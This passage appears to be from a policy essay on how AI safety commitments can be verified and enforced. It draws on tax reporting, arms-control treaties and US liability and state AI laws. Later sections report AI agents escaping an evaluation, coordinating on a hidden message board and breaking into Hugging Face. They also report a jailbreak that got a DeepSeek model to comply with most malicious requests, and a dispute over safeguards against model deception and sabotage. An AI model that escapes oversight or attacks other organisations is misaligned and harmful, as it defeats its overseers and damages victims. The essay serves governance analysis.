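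Some countries, including the United States, have also not joined the common standard. The United States used FATCA to force foreign banks to report to it, but the EU Tax Observatory's *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency* (2026) points out that not every country has an agreement under which the United States sends information in return.

### Which facts about AI developers leave a record with someone else?

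The tax evidence suggests asking of each AI rule whether anyone except the developer could show that the developer broke it. The answer varies a great deal:

| Fact about a developer | Who else may have a record | What that record can miss |
|---|---|---|
| How many advanced chips it bought | The chip maker and its distributors | Resold chips, and what the buyer does with them |
| How much computing power it rented | The cloud provider | Work in the developer's own data centres |
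| How a released model behaves | Anyone who tests it | Models the developer uses only in-house |
| What outside testers found | The testers | Anything the developer did not let them test |
| Whether a model broke into another organisation | The victim | Break-ins that the victim never noticed |
| What data it trained on | Companies that sold it data, and websites that logged its visits | Data from other sources, and what the developer did with it |
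| What its own safety tests found | Its employees | Everything, unless an employee speaks up |

Chip and cloud records come closest to a bank's report, because a supplier creates them as part of its normal business. However, they show only what went into a model. A tax inspector can estimate a pizzeria's hidden sales from the flour it bought, but a regulator cannot work out from a developer's chip count whether it tested a model's ability to help with weapons.

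The promises that matter most for safety are near the bottom of the table. Whether a developer ran a dangerous test, what the test showed and whether managers ignored the result are all more like the plumber's cash than the nurse's salary. Developers' honesty on these points rests mainly on goodwill, so a high rate of reported compliance is weak evidence of actual compliance. This does not mean that developers lie about 40% of their tests.

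A regulator could test this with a comparison like the Danish one. It could ask developers for some facts that it can check against suppliers' records and some that it cannot yet check, then audit a sample of both. If developers reported both kinds accurately, goodwill would be the more likely explanation. If they were accurate only about the facts it could already check, the regulator would know to focus its inspections on the others.

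Rules can also create third-party records where none exist. For example, if the auditors under the White House accord had to send their findings directly to a public authority as well as to the company's board, the company could no longer decide what the authority learned. The EU's whistleblower channel similarly lets employees report facts that only they know.

Even a large fine needs a reasonable chance of detection to deter violations. If skipping a required test would save a developer 1% of its turnover, the AI Office's maximum fine of 3% outweighs the saving only when the chance of detection is above one in three. At the 1% audit rate in the tax example, the expected fine would be 0.03% of turnover.

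### Where the comparison with tax breaks down

A tax authority with the right figures can calculate how much a person owes, but nobody can calculate how much safety a developer owes, or read it from a supplier's invoice. If regulators settle for a number that is easy to check, such as the computing power used in training, some developers may stay just below the threshold, as the church members stayed just above €10.

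Third parties in AI may also have weaker reasons to be honest than employers do. An employer usually deducts wages as a cost, so hiding them would raise its own tax bill. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have invested in AI developers that buy their computing power, and may not want to expose a company whose success makes them money. When Google trains its own models in its own data centres, there is no outside provider to report on it, just as a self-employed person has no employer to report their income.

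Detection is easier in one respect for AI than for tax, because there are few frontier developers. Denmark has millions of taxpayers and can audit only a few of them thoroughly each year. A regulator could inspect every frontier developer every year, which would raise *p* even for facts that leave no record elsewhere. But that would require skilled staff, and the AI Office has few.

Timing also matters more in AI than in tax. The IRS expects to recover about $90 billion of the unpaid tax for 2022 through late payments and enforcement, and money that arrives late is still useful. A regulator that discovered a skipped test a year after a serious accident could punish the developer but not undo the harm. Tax-style checks therefore suit harms that add up slowly better than a catastrophe that can happen only once.

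Automatic exchange works because money in an account is held by a bank, which necessarily knows about it. When someone alters an open-weight model at home, there is no cloud provider to report it, and chip records would not help if the model runs on an ordinary computer.

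## Can a norm change actors that never accept it?

Tax enforcement works when someone has power over the taxpayer or the bank. A norm might also affect actors whom nobody has power over. If enough others come to treat a practice as unacceptable, even those who never promised to avoid it may do less of it. Arms control is a hard test of this idea because a state that refuses a weapons treaty often wants the weapon, and no higher authority can take it away.

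A treaty could still affect such a state. Stigma can make the weapon embarrassing to use. Manufacturers and investors may abandon it, leaving the state to make its own at a higher price. Allies that have joined may refuse to store the weapon or take part in operations that use it. Armed forces that train without it for 20 years may stop believing they need it. In the earlier formula, stigma, lost suppliers and pressure from allies raise *k*, and a change of habit lowers *g*.

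### Landmines outside the Mine Ban Treaty

An antipersonnel mine explodes when someone steps on or touches it, whether a soldier or a farmer. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 prohibits its members from using, making, storing or transferring these mines. By November 2025 it had 166 members, according to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the annual report of the campaign groups that promote the ban. The 31 states outside the treaty included the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and both Koreas.

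Members have destroyed more than 55 million mines. Some would have scrapped theirs anyway, which is the selection problem again, so the conduct of non-members is a better test of whether the norm spread. ICBL-CMC's list of producers gives this picture of the non-members that have made mines:

| Position in late 2025 | Non-members |
|---|---|
| Had stopped production | Egypt, Israel, Nepal, United States |
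| Not known to be producing, but had not promised to stop for good | Armenia, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Pakistan, Singapore, Vietnam |
| Appeared to be producing or developing mines | India, Myanmar, Russia, South Korea |

Twelve of the 16 were therefore not known to be making mines, although no treaty required them to stop. But a state with a large stockpile doesn't need to make more, so a pause in production is weaker evidence of the norm's influence than a commitment to stop would be. South Korea's last known production was in 2011, yet a new artillery-fired mine is due to enter mass production there in 2030 or 2031.

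In Singapore, investors may have changed a company's conduct without changing the state's position. Singapore Technologies Engineering, the country's only known producer of antipersonnel mines, announced in 2015 that it no longer designed, made or sold them. Norway's state investment fund had excluded the company over its mines more than a decade earlier. Singapore's government still defends the right to acquire such weapons.

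The norm has done least to restrain the states most determined to use mines. Myanmar's armed forces have laid them every year since ICBL-CMC's first report in 1999. Russia has used them extensively in Ukraine since invading in 2022, and Iran and North Korea reportedly laid them along their borders in 2024 and 2025. At least 70 non-state armed groups have promised since 1997 to stop using mines, but other groups were still laying them in more than ten countries.

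Diplomatic support for the treaty is a poor guide to whether the norm has changed a state. The UN General Assembly votes every year on a resolution in favour of the treaty, and support rose from 142 states in 1997 to 173 in 2024. More than a dozen countries joined the treaty after first voting for the resolution, so for some of them the vote may have been a step towards accepting the ban. But the vote doesn't commit a state to anything, and Singapore votes in favour while rejecting a total ban.

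### How far the norm reached the United States

The United States has behaved more like a member of the Mine Ban Treaty than any other large military power outside it. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, reports that the country made no new mines, used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none until 2024. It also gave more money for mine clearance than any other country.

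The treaty cannot have caused all of this restraint. The United States stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in October 1992, five years before the treaty existed. For much of the following period it fought insurgents and needed open roads, so its *g* was probably low. Its allies may have added some pressure, since every other NATO member belonged to the treaty until the end of 2025.

US policy has also changed with almost every president. Bill Clinton championed a ban early on but did not join the treaty, arguing that US forces needed mines in Korea. In 2014 Barack Obama's government banned production and promised to look for ways to join eventually, as Just Security reported. It also ruled out using the mines outside the Korean Peninsula. Donald Trump's government allowed production and use again in January 2020, according to the Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines*.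 Joe Biden restored the limits in June 2022, then announced two shipments of mines to Ukraine in late 2024.

In December 2025 the Department of War (2025) again removed the geographic limits on mines and let senior commanders authorise their use. Its interim policy still bans persistent mines, which stay dangerous indefinitely, and requires every mine to destroy itself within 30 days and have a backup that deactivates it. The Mine Ban Treaty prohibits even these mines, so the policy falls well short of the norm. But when the department dropped Biden's restrictions, it kept a rule that protects civilians and is in some respects stricter than the weaker mines agreement the United States has accepted. Stigma may explain part of this, although an army that expects to advance also has its own reasons to want its mines to expire.

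### What the casualty figures can and cannot show

Earlier editions of the Landmine Monitor recorded about 9,000 casualties in 1999 and fewer than 4,000 in 2013 from mines and other explosives left over from war. The number has since risen, reaching 6,279 in 2024 and 6,929 in 2025, the highest figure since 2020, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026).

These totals are a rough measure of the norm's effect, because they include casualties from unexploded bombs and mines from old wars. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) gives 1,891 casualties in Myanmar and 1,602 in Syria for 2025. Neither country belongs to the treaty, and together they account for half the world total. Syria's figure rose by 587 in a year, about nine-tenths of the global increase, mainly because civilians were returning to already contaminated land. Myanmar's figure fell from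 2,029 the year before.

More worryingly for the treaty, casualties from factory-made rather than improvised antipersonnel mines tripled between 2020 and 2024 to 1,540, the most since 2011. Much of the harm therefore comes from actors outside the treaty, as with nudifier sites. But we can't tell from these figures how many more people would have died if members had kept and used their 55 million mines.

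### The withdrawals of 2025

For a quarter of a century no state left the treaty. In March 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving, citing the growing threat from Russia and Belarus. Finland followed in April. All five gave formal notice that summer, and their withdrawals took effect between 27 December 2025 and 20 February 2026. Lebanon has since joined, bringing the total to 162 members.

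Three of the five, Finland, Lithuania and Poland, indicated that they would produce mines, and Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reports that Poland and Finland plan to make millions of them.

The norm may have held only while it was easy to follow. These five states kept to the mine ban when war seemed unlikely and left when Russia's invasion of Ukraine made defensive weapons more valuable. All five had regularly voted for the UN resolution and condemned Russia's use of mines, so their public support did not predict what they would do under pressure.

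Their own armies had not considered the ban a serious handicap. Latvia's armed forces advised against withdrawal in January 2024, and their commander said there were far more efficient weapons than landmines. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that there was no current need to leave. Finland's forces said in 2022 that the mines were not a critical capability. The officers may have changed their minds as the threat grew, but Estonia's ministers recommended withdrawal only three months after their commander spoke to the committee.

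The five NATO members left the humanitarian treaty together, which may explain some of this. A country that left alone would have faced all the criticism, but the five could share it. If so, leaving became less damaging to their reputations while staying became more of a disadvantage. A norm that relies on reputation can then weaken quickly, because each departure makes the next one less embarrassing.

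Other cases count against the simplest version of the argument. Norway also borders Russia, but it stayed in the treaty and criticised the withdrawals. Lebanon joined soon after a war on its own territory. The five countries that left also gave the required six months' notice instead of secretly breaking the treaty.

Ukraine's war with Russia put the norm under far greater pressure. In July 2025 Ukraine notified the UN that it was suspending the Mine Ban Treaty until the war ended. The treaty has no provision for suspension and does not let a state withdraw during an armed conflict. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) calls the suspension unlawful and notes that several states objected. The treaty's members also rejected it at their annual meeting that December but imposed no penalty.

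Ukraine had already missed its 2010 deadline for destroying its stockpile. In April 2025 its official report still said the country did not make antipersonnel mines, while Ukrainian groups were raising money on social media to 3D-print thousands of them for drones to drop. The stigma apparently kept such production out of official reports but did not stop it during an invasion. In the formula, *k* was above zero, but *g* was higher for a state fighting for its survival.

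### A secret breach and a shortage of uranium

A norm can also fail without anyone leaving the treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, making or storing biological weapons, but has no inspection system. The United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969, so the convention required little new from it. The Soviet Union signed and then expanded its programme, much of it hidden behind Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business.

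In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned much more about the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had breached the Biological Weapons Convention. The norm against these weapons made the Soviet Union put some effort into hiding its work, but did not make it stop.

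Without inspections, the United States also could not prove its own restraint. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that Soviet scientists had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) does have inspections. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency checks their nuclear material. Selection is a problem here too, because governments that never wanted a bomb had good reason to join.

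In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) used the treaties each state had joined to estimate how inclined it was to make such commitments, and accounted for this when comparing NPT members with non-members. Membership was still associated with a lower chance of pursuing nuclear weapons. A general willingness to join treaties is an imperfect guide to whether a government secretly wants a bomb, so the difference may still partly reflect which states chose to join. But the result is evidence that a security treaty can do more than attract states that were already cooperative.

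This evidence is about members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, however. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. The treaty's supporters used trade to reach states like these. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on conditions for selling nuclear fuel and equipment. Since 1992 the group's rules have generally required buyers without recognised nuclear-weapon status to accept inspections at all their nuclear facilities.

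India kept its weapons and refused the Nuclear Suppliers Group's terms, but this left it short of uranium by the mid-2000s, and some of its power reactors ran well below capacity. In 2008 the group gave India an exemption after it agreed to separate its civilian reactors from its military programme, accept inspections at the civilian ones and continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests. The suppliers won some concessions, though not disarmament, from a state that had rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistan partly escaped the controls through a smuggling network and help from China, which did not join the group until 2004.

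### Why inspection often reveals too much

Inspections may help a lot, but few arms agreements have them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that the information that proves a state is complying can also make the state easier to attack. To show that it has no hidden missiles, for example, a state might have to open all its bases, which would also give its rivals a complete list of targets.

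An arms control agreement is possible only if inspectors can see enough of a state's military activity to catch cheating without seeing so much that the state becomes dangerously exposed. Limits on missile silos met this condition in the 1970s because satellites could count the silos without anyone entering a base. Biological weapons are harder to limit because a state can hide a serious violation in a small laboratory.

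Coe and Vaynman find the problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers in the Cold War. They estimate that failures of arms control in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries. The United States raised both sides of the problem in 2001 when it rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that inspections would not reliably catch cheats and could expose its biodefence work and companies' trade secrets.

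The same trade-off would affect inspections of AI developers. An inspector who reads a developer's training code to confirm a safety test could also learn how to copy the model. Counting the developer's chips would reveal less but provide little evidence about safety. American and Chinese developers have no agreement to inspect each other, so any influence of Western safety pledges on Chinese companies has to come mostly through norms.

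### Did Western safety pledges change Chinese developers?

The language of the pledges clearly spread. In December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Z.ai, signed safety commitments drawn up by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China. Singer (2025), in the Carnegie Endowment's *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, noted that the text closely resembled the Seoul pledge. The companies promised to red-team their models, set up safety teams and be open about what their models can and cannot do.

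Domestic politics could also have produced the Chinese commitments. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership had called for a system to oversee AI safety, and companies that depend on the government's goodwill had reason to respond. The commitments also left out Seoul's central promise, to publish a safety policy.

Published policies show less change. None of the 12 companies on METR's list was Chinese, although three Chinese companies had signed the Seoul commitments. The clearest sign that the idea had spread was a framework with "red lines" for catastrophic risks, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published in July 2025. But the laboratory is a state-backed research institute, not one of China's main commercial developers. A year later, the Future of Life Institute gave Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek low grades, which also suggest limited change, although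 Chinese companies may give their regulators documents that the institute could not see.

In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards. The American models tested for comparison complied with 8%. The center belongs to a rival government, but small choices in test design can't explain so large a difference. Nine months after DeepSeek promised to red-team its models, its safeguards were still not close to American ones, at least against this technique.

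Chinese law explains more of what these companies do. Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks to test for, mostly related to content, including threats to state power, discrimination and breaches of privacy. A model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones. A company that fails can lose access to its home market before it has earned anything there, so *k* is high.

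Chinese developers seem to have worked hardest on the risks that their regulator checks, which would explain why a model might reliably avoid politically sensitive answers but be easy to talk into helping with a cyberattack. China's rules also do not cover models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China, so research models and services for foreigners could have weaker safeguards.

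Z.ai's restricted early release of GLM-5.3 in 2026 fits the idea of a spreading norm better, because it resembled Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview four months earlier. Z.ai may have copied a practice it had come to see as responsible. It may also have wanted to protect Chinese networks or satisfy officials in Beijing, who have as much reason as Western governments to fear a powerful hacking tool. Domestic pressure would less easily explain a similar delay over a biological risk that no Chinese regulator tests for.

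## How does a voluntary standard become a legal duty?

Norms work on actors who care what others think of them. Courts and regulators can go further by holding an actor liable for ignoring a standard it never accepted, or for breaking one it publicly adopted. Most of the legal tools for this are much older than AI.

### What careful companies do can count against the rest

In a negligence case, someone who was harmed sues another party for failing to take reasonable care. No statute has to list the precautions in advance. An industry's usual practice is evidence of what reasonable care requires, but the court can demand more.

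The classic American case is the Second Circuit's *The T. J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. A working radio would have picked up storm warnings in time for the tugs to take shelter, but the only sets on board were the masters' own, and they did not work. Only one company on that coast equipped its tugs with radios, so the owner had followed common practice. Judge Learned Hand still ruled against the owner. He wrote that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a useful device, and that for some precautions "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission", a rule he applied to radios because they were cheap and fairly reliable.

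In a 1947 case Hand expressed the idea as an inequality. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the accident it would prevent and *L* is the loss. Suppose a $2 million test would remove a 1% chance that a model escapes and causes $500 million of damage. *P* × *L* is $5 million, so skipping the test is careless.

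Courts have little data from which to estimate *P*, the probability of harm, for new kinds of AI accident, but other companies' conduct is good evidence about *B*, the burden of taking precautions. If three developers run a test before every release, a fourth can hardly argue that the test is impractical. Published safety policies could therefore become evidence against developers that never signed a pledge.

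The same evidence can protect a developer that followed a common but weak practice. *The T. J. Hooper* allows a court to reject that defence but does not require it to. In medical malpractice cases, American courts have traditionally let the profession's own customs set the standard of care. If they treated AI developers the same way, the industry would largely set its own legal duties.

A victim must also show that the missing precaution would have prevented the harm. That was fairly easy to show when tugs had sailed into a forecast storm. The victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack might have to prove what the developer would have found if it had run the test.

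### When a broken promise is deceptive

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits deceptive business practices. The FTC, the main US consumer protection agency, has to show that a company's statement was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them, but not that the company meant to deceive anyone. A company is free to promise nothing about privacy, but breaking a promise it has made can be illegal.

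The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of section 5, so it seeks an order that governs the company's conduct for years, and it can seek fines if the company breaks the order. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over broken privacy promises. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order.

The FTC has applied the same law to claims about AI. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. In a test on general text, the detector was right only 53% of the time.

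Many AI safety pledges would be harder to enforce this way. A promise to share information with governments may not affect anyone's choice of chatbot, and a company that "aims" to do something has not clearly broken its word if it fails.

Investors can also be victims of a false promise. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers had used to get into government networks. The security statement on SolarWinds' website described strong passwords and careful limits on access, while employees warned internally of serious weaknesses. In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case but let the fraud claims over the security statement proceed. The SEC dropped those claims in November 2025 and said its decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases.

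The 2024 ruling still shows that a general statement on a website can support a fraud claim. But no court decided whether SolarWinds had committed fraud, and a regulator is an uncertain source of *k* because it can drop a case even after two years.

State attorneys general can act under their states' consumer protection laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is investigating OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face and subpoenaed the company at the end of September 2026 (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Alabama's attorney general had issued a subpoena in August (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes reports that the FTC was likely to escalate a probe of OpenAI and other developers.

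### Contracts that make a false claim expensive

A government contract can turn voluntary guidance into a legal duty. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) cannot order private companies to follow its cybersecurity guidance, but the Department of Defense requires many of its suppliers to meet the 110 requirements in one NIST standard. A supplier that falsely says it complies risks being sued under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses plus a penalty for each false claim.

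The defence contractor MORSECORP gave itself a score of 104 out of a possible 110 on this standard. In July 2022 a consultant told it that the true score was −142. MORSECORP corrected the official record almost a year later, three months after receiving a subpoena, and paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the case. Other companies have also paid to settle claims about cybersecurity:

| Company | Year | Settlement | What the government or a whistleblower alleged |
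|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | 2022 | $9 million | Misled defence and space agencies about its security |
| Health Net Federal Services and its parent, Centene | 2025 | $11.3 million | Falsely certified the security of a military health programme |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | 2025 | $8.4 million | Used a non-compliant system for defence work |
| Illumina | 2025 | $9.8 million | Sold agencies genetic sequencers with software flaws |

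These cases were settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The sums are small for the largest of these companies. The law may help more by exposing false claims, because a whistleblower can start a case and usually receives 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The person who reported MORSECORP received $851,000. This gives employees who know that a safety claim is false a reason to tell the government, even about facts that leave no record outside the company.

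California already requires AI vendors seeking state contracts to address risks that include bias, civil rights violations and harmful content, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

An agreement with a regulator can work similarly. OpenAI needed the California attorney general's approval to restructure as a for-profit company in 2025. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, describes a binding agreement that requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. OpenAI could rewrite its own policy, but it would need the state's consent to be released from the agreement.

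Contracts bind only companies that want something from the other side. A nudifier site has no reason to bid for a government contract.

### Safe harbours

A *safe harbour* gives legal protection to those who follow a named standard. Ohio's Data Protection Act, in force since 2018, gives a business a defence against negligence and similar claims after a data breach if it had a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. The law doesn't require a programme, but a business that wants to keep the defence has to update its programme within a year when the framework changes.

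The incentive reduces *g*, the gain from ignoring the standard. Suppose a company expects breach lawsuits to cost it $300,000 a year on average, and the defence would halve that. The defence would save the company $150,000 a year, so it should adopt a programme that costs $100,000 even if it expects no other benefit. The defence is worth nothing to a company that victims can't find or sue, because that company already expects to pay nothing.

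Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans a short list of practices, such as developing AI with the intention of encouraging suicide. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's generative AI guidance or a similar framework. The defence is narrower than a general immunity for following NIST's guidance, and it rewards companies for looking for their own mistakes.

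A weak standard is dangerous because it also protects those who follow it. A 2025 draft of California's SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI systems, giving their developers a defence against some civil claims, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Certifiers that depended on developers for business could have competed by being lenient, leaving people harmed by certified models to bear the losses.

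### Why publication has to be compulsory

Used alone, the law on broken promises can punish the wrong companies. Suppose careful developers consider ten safety tests worthwhile:

| Developer | Tests promised | Tests run | Broken promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deception law can apply only to A, even though A ran the most tests. A's lawyers would sensibly tell it to promise fewer tests next time, and C would learn that it can avoid liability under that law by promising nothing.

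California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so they can no longer choose to publish nothing. According to Glassman, in *California's SB 53*, and other lawyers, the law covers developers whose models take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and the framework duty applies to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The framework must address catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model.

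Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which are among the hardest risks for outsiders to see. The default is every three months, but Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* quotes a provision that lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule. The California Legislature exempted these summaries and incident reports from public records requests, so customers and researchers will not learn much from them directly.

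New York's RAISE Act has almost the same scope as California's SB 53, although it covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York and exempts universities' academic research, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California.

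A developer can still publish an undemanding framework. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill set no particular standards and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. In the example, C could no longer stay silent, but it could admit to doing very little. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) notes that a company can also drop a commitment by updating its framework. The company must, however, publish and justify any significant change.

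*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Publishing frameworks also makes negligence law more useful. If A's framework lists ten tests, someone harmed by C's model can use that list to argue that a reasonable developer would have run them.

California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. That is 0.005% of revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have tied penalties to the cost of the computing power used to train the model, according to the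 Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The fine for a first violation could have reached 10% of that cost, or $100 million for a model trained with $1 billion of computing.

### The first complaint and the incident the law missed

The first public complaint under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as "high". The Midas Project said this rating required protections against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research.

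OpenAI replied that the framework required those protections only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed the model could not. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for such independence. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

The dispute exposes a weakness in making a company's own policy enforceable. The company chooses the words, so it can leave itself room to argue. Because a precise framework is easier to enforce than a vague one, the company has an incentive to be vague. A regulator could reduce that incentive by requiring every framework to state which test results trigger which safeguards.

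SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. At a hearing on 10 August, a state emergency services official said that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The law covers a limited set of incidents that occur outside evaluations, and OpenAI's agents had escaped during an evaluation. OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

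OpenAI allowed two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, and the public learned much of the detail from them. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a hidden message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had noticed irregular behaviour in May, but it limited the groups to 18 days of activity. They also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. An investigator with legal powers would not have needed to accept those terms.

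OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The company had opposed SB 1047. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident.

### Outside audits and federal pre-emption

The law firm Akerman points out that neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its framework. Illinois tried to close this gap with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first US law to require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must check whether the company follows its framework.

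According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), most of the Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, but the audit duty starts a year later. A developer may not operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a current disclosure statement and paying a fee. This makes disclosure a condition of entering the Illinois market.

California has started with AI auditors. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the register must be ready by 1 January 2029, when the state will bar unregistered people from carrying out the audits the law covers. OpenAI supported both bills, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, arguing that national and international standards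 were still developing.

These laws regulate audits but do not require every frontier developer to get one. California does require audits in the narrower field of companion chatbots. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), SB 1119, signed on 10 September, requires operators to obtain independent child safety audits and lets children who suffer actual harm sue.

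Signatories of the White House accord are due to hire auditors two years before California's register has to exist, and Illinois will require audits one year before. Early auditors may therefore set the profession's customs before California's rules on independence apply. If those customs are lax, later auditors could adopt them.

A federal law could displace these state laws, because under the US constitution a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, which is called pre-emption. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. That month 24 state attorneys general, including California's Bonta, opposed a possible attempt by the Federal Communications Commission to override state AI laws, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes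 FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, but the three state laws are so alike that Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes them as essentially a national framework. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI calls the approach "reverse federalism". When a developer publishes its framework to comply with California's law, customers and courts in the other 49 states can use it too.

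### Whom liability misses

A court can make someone pay only if the victim can identify them, bring them before the court and collect the money. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudifier sites in August 2024. By the following summer, ten of the sites were offline or no longer available in California, and one company, Briver, had agreed to pay $100,000. Lawsuits can therefore work against some actors outside a voluntary standard. But a site that blocks Californians can still harm people elsewhere, and its operator can open another under a new name.

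The first step is harder when an attacker uses an open-weight model, because the victim may never learn which model it was, let alone who removed its safeguards.

Some developers are easy to find but could not pay for the harm they might cause. Suppose a company with $50 million in assets has a 1% chance of causing a $1 billion accident, and a $2 million precaution would prevent it. The expected harm is $10 million, so the precaution is well worth its cost. But the company can lose no more than $50 million, so its own expected loss is only $500,000, and it saves money by skipping the precaution. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. The larger the possible catastrophe, the more developers are judgment-proof, including some very rich ones.

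### What insurers require and exclude

Insurance could help with this problem, because an insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to demand precautions. Cyber insurers already commonly ask whether a business uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and may refuse cover if it does not.

A business that gives its insurer a false answer can lose its policy. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The manufacturer had said that it protected administrators' accounts with multi-factor authentication, but Travelers found that it used it only for the firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy as if it had never existed. The manufacturer's insurance depended on using the technology, even though no law required it.

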